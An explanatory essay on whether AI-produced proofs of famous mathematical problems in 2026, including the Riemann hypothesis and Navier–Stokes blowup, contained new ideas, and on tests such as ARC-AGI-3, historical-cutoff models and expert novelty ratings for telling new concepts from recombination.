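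## Did the open problems that AI solved in 2026 need new ideas?

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A computer can check that such a proof is correct, but not whether the solver needed a new idea. To find out, we have to identify what is new in each proof and whether a person or an AI model contributed it.

Sophie Huiberts (2026) writes in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Huiberts criticises OpenAI for neglecting this duty by spreading 372 results over 719 documents without properly crediting the ideas in them.

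### Counterexamples

The quickest way to settle some conjectures is to find a counterexample, and a search can find one without any new theory. In July 2026 Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and subtracting y² undoes it. The conjecture said that if a polynomial map multiplies every small area (or volume, for longer lists) by the same nonzero amount, then another polynomial map must undo it.

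To disprove this, you need only write down a map that meets the condition and two different inputs that it sends to the same output. Anyone can then check the example by algebra without knowing how the solver found it. But the search needs guidance. If a map has 20 coefficients, each a whole number from −10 to 10, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possibilities. A computer that checked a million a second would need about nine trillion years to try them all. Theorems about what a counterexample must look like can reduce that number, and so can a good sense of which forms are promising.

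Other counterexamples draw on a large theory, but not necessarily a new one. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found arrangements that do much better. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model solved a "somewhat famous" problem. The model replaced the grid with point sets from algebraic number theory. Its main addition was to apply this theory, which number theorists had developed for other purposes, to a problem in plane geometry.

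In early December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with another counterexample. If you rotate ordinary space about a vertical axis, every point on the axis stays on it, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The problem asked whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude built a transformation that doesn't. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such transformations decades earlier on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space. The article *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the five-page argument. Mathematicians have had only a few days to decide how much of the construction is new.

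### The zeros of the zeta function

A proof that covers infinitely many cases usually reveals more about its ideas than a single example does. The best documented such proof from 2026 concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so we can picture it as a point on a plane. The points where the function returns zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that their real part is always exactly ½, which puts them on a vertical line called the critical line.

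The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. Mathematicians have worked for a century to show that at least some share of them do. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many lie on the line. In 1974 Norman Levinson introduced a new method and raised the proven share to a third. Others refined his method until the share reached 41.6% in 2020. In August 2026 Claude raised it to 67.2% without using Levinson's method.

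Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Claude combined two bodies of earlier work. One began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery used the primes to limit how many zeros are multiple. For example, x² has a double zero at x = 0, which mathematicians count twice. Roughly, for every 300 zeros counted this way, the squares of the distinct zeros' multiplicities add up to at most 400.

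If all 300 zeros are simple, meaning not multiple, the squares of their multiplicities add up to 300. Each double zero replaces two simple ones and contributes 2² = 4 instead of 2, which raises the total by 2. The total can rise by at most 100, so there can be at most 50 double zeros, which replace 100 simple ones. Triple zeros raise the total even more for each simple zero they replace, so at least 200 of the 300 zeros must be simple.

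Montgomery had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. Without it, zeros off the critical line can contribute negative amounts, so a small total may only mean that positive and negative contributions cancelled. More recently, Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh showed that the calculation with primes works without the hypothesis. Goldston and Suriajaya then identified where the rest of the argument still depended on it, and asked in print what would follow if someone removed that dependence.

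The other body of work concerns a formula by André Weil that combines a function's values at all the zeros into one number. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if no suitable function makes this number negative. In 2000 Enrico Bombieri showed that in finite versions of the formula, you can count the zeros off the line by counting the independent directions in which the result is negative.

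### The step that Claude added

Claude joined the two by putting the information about many zeros into one large table of numbers, or matrix. A matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, which measure how much it stretches space in particular directions. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, relies on four facts about them. For 300 zeros, and ignoring small errors, they are:

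- Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue.
- Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair adds at most one positive eigenvalue, along with a negative one.
- The eigenvalues add up to 300.
- Their squares add up to 400.

The last two facts come from Montgomery's calculation and don't depend on the Riemann hypothesis. By a standard inequality, the number of positive eigenvalues must be at least 300²/400, or 225. If all the zeros were on the line, there could be up to 300 positive eigenvalues. Every pair off the line lowers that maximum by one, because it accounts for two zeros but adds only one positive eigenvalue. So at most 75 pairs, or 150 zeros, can be off the line, and at least half of the zeros must be on it.

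That was already better than 41.6%. A sharper inequality, which treats the contributions from on the line and off the line separately, raised the proportion from 50% to about 66.7%. A better choice of functions then raised it to 67.2%.

Earlier researchers needed each zero's contribution to be positive. Claude let some contributions be negative and counted positive and negative directions across the whole space at once. Anthropic attributes the result to "the courage to treat the entire space" this way.

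### How Claude found it

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half co-ordinating about 60 copies of itself (subagents). According to Anthropic, two of these developed the key ideas, 13 supplied ideas to those two, and 30 tried and failed to develop their own. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped to write the paper. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

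The subagent that made the breakthrough was supposed to be limiting the number of negative directions. That task turned out to be useless, because the subagent found no negative directions when it calculated them from the primes. It then noticed that counting positive directions gave information about how many zeros were on the line. The copy of Claude in charge thought the claim was probably wrong, and sent it to three reviewers who each looked for a different kind of error and couldn't see one another's work. They also ran the argument on similar functions for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument had implied more zeros on the line than those functions have, it would have been wrong.

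When Sumner asked whether the result could be improved, another subagent found the sharper inequality. So Sumner influenced how long Claude searched and when it tried to improve the result, but Claude supplied the mathematics. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, later studied the argument and related it to earlier research.

### Combination or new idea?

Anthropic presents the discovery as a combination of earlier results. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that further progress had depended on "a new real idea" and that Claude appears to have supplied one. Both can be right, because the idea that the problem had lacked can be a new combination of earlier results.

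The parts were old. Montgomery's calculation and Bombieri's observation were in print, and the linear algebra relied on James Joseph Sylvester's nineteenth-century law and John von Neumann's twentieth-century inequality. Specialists had most of these parts and knew exactly where they were stuck, but Claude's subagents downloaded 54 papers and found no earlier use of this combination. Someone had to think of counting positive directions, and refining Levinson's method further would not have led to that idea.

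It is less clear that the step is a new concept. The step gives several results at once, including one about simple zeros and others about functions related to the zeta function. But Claude's paper shows that an argument using only this information cannot prove that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple. Maynard saw no way for such approaches to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof that came three months later used a different approach.

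Andrew Sutherland of MIT drew another lesson, that AI could do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people give it. Nobody had asked Claude to improve the 41.6% figure. It took up that question only because one of its searches unexpectedly produced an answer.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

In the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, AI helped to complete an approach that people had already started. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In one version of the problem, the fluid is pushed by an outside force, which must remain smooth.

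OpenAI published a proof of blowup with a smooth outside force on 8 September 2026. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents reached the solution in 88 hours, and also highlights the human research that preceded it. The day before OpenAI's publication, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had released similar results for simpler equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had used AI models extensively.

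Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and said that neither he, Alpöge nor a language model had started that line of research. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains the idea in two posts. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) describes how to build the solution in rounds. You begin with a flow that varies slowly from place to place and add a small, much finer ripple. You adjust the outside force so that the combined flow still obeys the equations, then add an even finer ripple to the result and repeat.

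Tao (2026) adds in the shorter post that the slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, but the ripple barely affects the slower flow. Each ripple becomes dominant just before blowup, in time for the next round. If the ripples remain large while the adjustments to the force become tiny, the speed can become infinite even though the force stays under control.

Keeping the force smooth is hard. Suppose that in each round the ripples become ten times finer and the adjustments to the force become 100 times smaller. Because the ripples are finer, the adjustments' rate of change shrinks only tenfold per round. The rate of change of that rate doesn't shrink at all, and the rate of change after that grows tenfold, so the force is rough when you look closely enough. For the force to be smooth, the adjustments have to shrink by ever larger factors.

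Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved blowup with rough forces. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant of this method that worked with smooth forces and for more equations, and Tao thought it very likely that the variant would also work for Navier–Stokes. People and AI had therefore jointly improved an existing method.

OpenAI's result also uses an outside force. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else was taking this approach, and that a model wouldn't arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He said people at OpenAI acknowledged that they began only after hearing about the pair's progress, and that they had started with the unforced problem and given the model easier problems first, including Euler. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Buckmaster had not yet seen OpenAI's proof and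 didn't claim to know how the model had found it.

Whether the model chose the approach or received a hint matters to the question of new ideas. A hint about which of 1,000 approaches was working would cut a blind search by a factor of 1,000, but it wouldn't contain the proof, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were already public. In either case, the forced approach came from people, and OpenAI's model was the first to complete the proof.

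It is also harder than usual to see what the model added. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues show that OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to its written one (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A mathematician who studies the written proof for new ideas may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

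### Navier–Stokes without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that fluids can blow up without an outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof followed "one of the expected paths", which has two stages. The proof didn't extend the method of adding ripples.

The first stage uses a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales. Each repetition might be half the size of the last, move twice as fast and take a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, all of them together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1⅓ seconds. The speed doubles with each of the infinitely many repetitions, so it exceeds every limit within that time.

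A computer's approximation isn't a proof, because small errors might grow and destroy the pattern. The second stage, which mathematicians call perturbation theory, is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. This requires strict limits on every error, but the general strategy was well known.

In September, before this proof existed, Tao (2026) called the search for a suitable approximate flow the more "mainstream" approach. He was discussing a promising candidate for the Euler equations that another team had found with a neural network. He warned that rigorously proving it was stable might still take enormous computational and theoretical effort. That suggests the main obstacle was the amount of difficult work, which AI helps with greatly, rather than a missing strategy.

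The two Navier–Stokes results used different approaches, and mathematicians had proposed both before AI completed them. Neither looks like a new theory of fluids. The proofs may still contain new ideas in the details, because a general plan doesn't specify how to control each error. Tao writes that the unforced proof is technically readable but needs more work before it is properly written.

### What the Riemann hypothesis seemed to require

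Many mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis itself to need something more original. In a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prized such problems partly because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created". He said the alternative was a connection between two areas that nobody had connected before. In October he still thought the problem was beyond the AI of the time, and speculated that people and AI might make further progress on it together around 2050.

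Alpöge released a proof the next month. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement. The verification also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

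### How the proof works

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Proving the analogue requires an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial with a zero at every solution, each repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions, and more repeats would lower that maximum further.

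You can test for a multiple zero by differentiating the polynomial (finding its rate of change). But whole numbers don't have rates of change, so mathematicians didn't know what multiplicity could mean in the original problem. The proof needs a substitute for multiplicity.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a detailed map of the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts. The first proves that, for each large number x in some ranges, certain sums over prime numbers can't be much greater than the square root of x. The ranges don't have to include every large x, but they have to occur arbitrarily far along the number line.

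The second part shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums past this limit. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sums vary by about x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is 10¹², a hundred times the square root of x. Since the sums stay below the limit throughout the chosen ranges, no such zero can exist. The third part uses the symmetry of the zeros to show that there are none to the left of the line either, since each would have a mirror image to the right.

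The last two parts use well-understood techniques, so almost all the difficulty is in the first. The first part uses theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The proof applies them in a very long chain, and each lift imitates some of the effect of multiplicity. It also needs tools from several other areas of modern number theory. Tao's first impression was that the argument used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large body of theory that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

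### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says he had been working towards combining two very different ideas that appeared together in a simplified version of the problem, one of which was "already new and shocking". He then guided the work to a similar setting in the full problem. From there, he says, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

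Alpöge's example is the length of the chain of theta lifts. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge says that the simpler ideas had already led the two of them to consider chains of theta lifts, so Claude didn't invent the whole strategy at that point. But he credits Claude with the crucial choice of length and says that there were tens of comparable moments.

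Alpöge may also have built on earlier AI work. His timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement of what he calls the Stepanov determinant. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI's releases early that month included a proof of the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They also included a separate proof that rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very far from the critical line. At least one of the shorter versions that followed has Stepanov's name in its title. If Alpöge built on these results, he and another company's AI developed an idea that OpenAI's AI had found.

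The Riemann Hypothesis result was much more of a joint achievement than the August result. Sumner couldn't have directed Claude's number theory, while Alpöge is an expert who worked with Claude for months. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone. That is plausible for the system as it was in the autumn, but nobody has published a comparison with the same model working without Alpöge.

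### Did the proof need anything new?

Marcus also wrote on 22 November that, as far as he had heard, no new techniques or concepts had "yet been introduced". He emphasised the proof's reliance on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far not identified any new type of mathematics that the proof required. Both compare the proof with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

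This comparison is weaker than it looks. No computer could find a proof of this length by trying steps blindly, so Claude must have had very good judgement about which steps to try, and Alpöge narrowed the search further. The theorem also needs much less argument than the original 17 million lines of code suggest. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves the same five theorems.

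When Marcus wrote, Alpöge's account already described a good candidate for a new technique, the chain of theta lifts, which gives mathematicians a way to imitate multiplicity where they previously had none. It is repeatable, since it works for Dirichlet L-functions as well as the zeta function, and Alpöge expects to extend it further. Alpöge is not a neutral judge of his own proof, but Marcus's only evidence was that he had not heard of anything new within two days of the proof's release.

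Number theorists' early comments give some support to both answers. Torres reports that Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This suggests that the proof recombines known work on a scale few people could attempt, because hardly anyone knows all those subjects well. But Torres also reports that Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what the proof's new ideas could make possible in number theory, so they assume it has some.

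Tao predicted in March that a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Using chains of theta lifts to do the job of Stepanov's multiplicity looks like a new connection. If closer study confirms this, Tao correctly predicted what the problem needed, though he misjudged how long AI would take to help find it. Marcus could also be partly right, since connecting two known areas doesn't require a new concept in either of them.

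### What people still have to work out

Nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of it, and that he decided not to publish a version in ordinary prose because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many mathematicians want to understand the proof, and on 1 December hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths).

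A human-readable account is under way, but the hardest part is unfinished. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide, written with help from three AI systems. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about sums over primes. It then reduces that inequality to 13 statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. Any new ideas are most likely in the part that the guide still takes from the Lean code.

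Until people understand that part, they can't tell how many of the ingredients the proof needs. A simpler version might use only a few of them, in which case the breadth that impressed Nuccio would partly reflect how Claude happened to find the proof. Mathematicians did simplify OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, posting ever simpler versions within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. Ben Green of Oxford found a particularly elegant one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and said he claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, produced a version of only three pages by looking for more elementary tools.

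It is also too early to tell whether the chain of theta lifts is a new concept or an ingenious step useful for one family of problems. If the test of a new concept is that it shortens many solutions, the answer depends on whether mathematicians can use the chain to shorten others. The derivative and the group became important over decades of use, and this idea has been public for two weeks. Williams concludes that the proof's length, breadth and rough state make it impossible to say whether it contains ideas that will help in other areas of mathematics.

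Tao sees new ideas as the main reason to work on these problems. He wrote in September that solving them is only a "proxy goal" for understanding, and that even an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less than people often claim if it comes without understanding.

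## What test would tell a new method from a recombination?

A test can separate two positions only if they predict different results. Suppose a sceptic who thinks AI can only recombine known ideas gives a model a 90% chance of passing a test, and someone who thinks AI can form new concepts gives it 95%. A pass should hardly change anyone's mind, because it is only 1.06 times as likely on the second view as on the first. If the sceptic had given the model a 5% chance, a pass would be 19 times as likely on the second view as on the first.

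Psychologists' creativity tests can mislead when the subject is a machine. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and the score measures how far apart they lie on a numerical map of word meanings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. A simple program that uses the map to pick distant words scores 94.1, though nobody would call it creative. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring language model, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

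### Learning unfamiliar rules

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on his work, summarises his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, but one needs 100 games and the other 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent.

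In the early versions of the ARC-AGI test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule, such as filling every closed loop with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), every task is unique and requires only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to count or what symmetry is.

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a typical person who is new to the game.

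If models could only repeat procedures from their training, they should do badly on ARC-AGI-3, and at first they did. The best official score in March was 0.51%. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. They often identified what a single action did but were wrong about how the whole game worked. ARC Prize's *Results* lists July scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. By 20 November, *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

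ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra made up a compact notation for each game and used it to write notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to get through a maze, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

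This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have memorised. It is much weaker evidence that they form new concepts, because the designers built every game from concepts people already have, and people can solve all the games. A player that combined those concepts well enough could score 100%. Astra's notation is a small example of naming something to shorten a plan, but each version was useful in only one game.

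The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%.

A low score can greatly understate what a model can do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off.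 Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they saw and use it to plan. This brought the score on the public games to 99% without any change to the models.

High scores can also mislead if a model has practised on similar material. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn that models' reasoning still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, which creates new forms of contamination. The winning systems also probably don't rest on one new principle. Frieder (2026) built a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, and in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* credits the score to many complementary choices in design and training.

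ARC Prize says its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has fixed rules and closed goals, unlike open-ended research. Faisal reports that the benchmark's successor, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Its designers will need a way to recognise ideas they haven't had themselves.

### Withholding the answer

One way around that problem is to withhold a known idea from the machine and see whether it can find it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on texts up to about 1911 and testing whether it can find general relativity. Einstein completed this theory, which explains gravity as the bending of space and time by matter, in 1915. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* that Tom Zahavy, also a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current models can't make the intellectual "leap" to a new idea.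 If he is right, they should fail Hassabis's test.

An examiner could grade the test by checking the model's numerical predictions. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory explains, so a model could adjust a formula until it gave that figure. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check, because nobody could measure it until the eclipse of 1919. Einstein calculated in 1911 that the light would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory doubled this to about 1.7. A model that derived both 43 and 1.7 from one set of equations would have done more than fit a formula to known data.

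But success wouldn't show that the model had gone beyond recombination. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published the mathematics for calculating with them by 1901. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry the following year. Someone who thinks all discoveries are combinations would expect a good enough model to pass. Success would refute the claim that AI can't do what Einstein did, but it wouldn't show whether he used a new method or recombined known ones.

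Several groups have trained models with historical cutoffs. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne made Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford made talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Michael Hla tried something close to Hassabis's test with a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described experiments that had puzzled physicists, the model's answers sometimes included the idea that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but it could not derive a theory by reasoning. None of these models has derived general relativity.

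We can conclude little from their failure so far, because the models are small and were trained on little text. The Ranke models were trained on about 80 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which share their design, were trained on about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. A model trained on only 80 billion tokens of modern text would be poor at physics too. To interpret a failure, researchers need a modern model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, that can solve problems of similar difficulty.

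Keeping later knowledge out of a model is also hard. A library may date a book by its first edition even though the scanned copy has a modern introduction. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Knowledge can also leak in after the reading stage, when developers teach a model to answer questions and have a modern model grade the answers. Each yes-or-no grade from someone who knows the right theory gives up to one bit of information, so 20 grades could in principle pick out one idea from about a million.

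A test question can itself be a hint. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) quotes Einstein and Leopold Infeld's view that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution". An examiner who asks a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff to reconcile gravity with special relativity has already chosen the problem for it.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using discoveries made after a modern model finished training, as *IdeaTaste* did with research published in 2026. The model then has plenty of knowledge, and the answer is less likely to be in its training text. But few discoveries in any one year are as large as general relativity.

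### Asking experts

Researchers can ask specialists how new an AI's ideas are, instead of comparing the ideas with a known answer. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 researchers in language processing to write up one idea each, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. A language model put all the proposals into the same style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine researchers then rated the proposals blind, using a ten-point scale for novelty. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ones 4.84.

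That result surprised people who expected AI to produce only familiar combinations, but there were reasons for caution. Most of the human writers had thought of their idea on the spot. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. When the system generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, so the reviewers saw proposals drawn from a much narrower range than 4,000 different ideas would have provided.

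In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out the ideas. Each expert was randomly assigned one idea, spent more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on some measures. An untested idea can seem new partly because nobody has found its flaws yet.

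An idea can also seem new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi tested for this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and asked them to look for the sources of the ideas. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased earlier methods or borrowed heavily from them without acknowledgement. Automatic plagiarism checkers were poor at finding these cases because the documents borrowed the method, not the wording.

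These studies used models that are now two years old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the method still has flaws. Reviewers' ratings measure how unexpected an idea is to a few people, who might think an idea that changed the rules of a field was wrong.

*TASTE*, from August 2026, tests whether AI can judge ideas. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, but on only 92 pairs of proposals, so the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way and the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

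On *TASTE*, a model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 could not pick the proposals that experts preferred. This matters to people who think recombination is enough, because they think much of the work is choosing which combinations to pursue. But *TASTE* treats the experts' preferences as correct. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, and nobody could tell this from bad judgement until somebody carried out the proposals. Current models look better on TasteVal, where experiments determine the score.

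### Tracing an idea's sources

If AI only recombines known methods, investigators should be able to trace each of its ideas to earlier work. But it can be hard to tell even whether an idea arose independently.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. That is more than two years of continuous work for a single agent. The system resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes, but nobody yet knew what the new enzymes did.

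Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

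The match has at least three possible explanations. Claude could have absorbed the Copenhagen work, which Anthropic's statement denies. People who knew the field could have steered the agents towards a promising area without having seen that work. Or the two groups could have made the same discovery independently at about the same time, as scientists often do. That would not be much of a coincidence if both searched public databases for the same kind of unusual pattern.

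To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need the training data, every instruction that people gave the agents, the agents' records of what they searched, and dated notes from Copenhagen. Even complete records might not settle the question, because a training set of many trillions of tokens may contain hints that nobody would recognise until they knew the answer. People's memories of where they got an idea are also unreliable.

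If the records showed that Claude worked alone, the finding would be independent, but not necessarily the product of a new method, since biologists already search genomes for unknown enzymes. The agents found a fact about bacteria. Like Röntgen's X-rays, it could become a new part for later inventions, no matter how ordinary the search was.

### Watching what others do with an idea

The most direct test of a new concept is whether other people later use it, because they have a reason to adopt an idea that shortens their work. If AI can form new concepts, some of its definitions should appear in other people's work; otherwise, its results should remain isolated.

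In formal mathematics, researchers could measure this by freezing a library such as Mathlib on a given date, adding a definition written by an AI, and checking whether it saves more lines in the existing proofs than it takes to set up. Freezing the library would also settle in advance which parts count as known, so nobody could choose them later to suit their argument.

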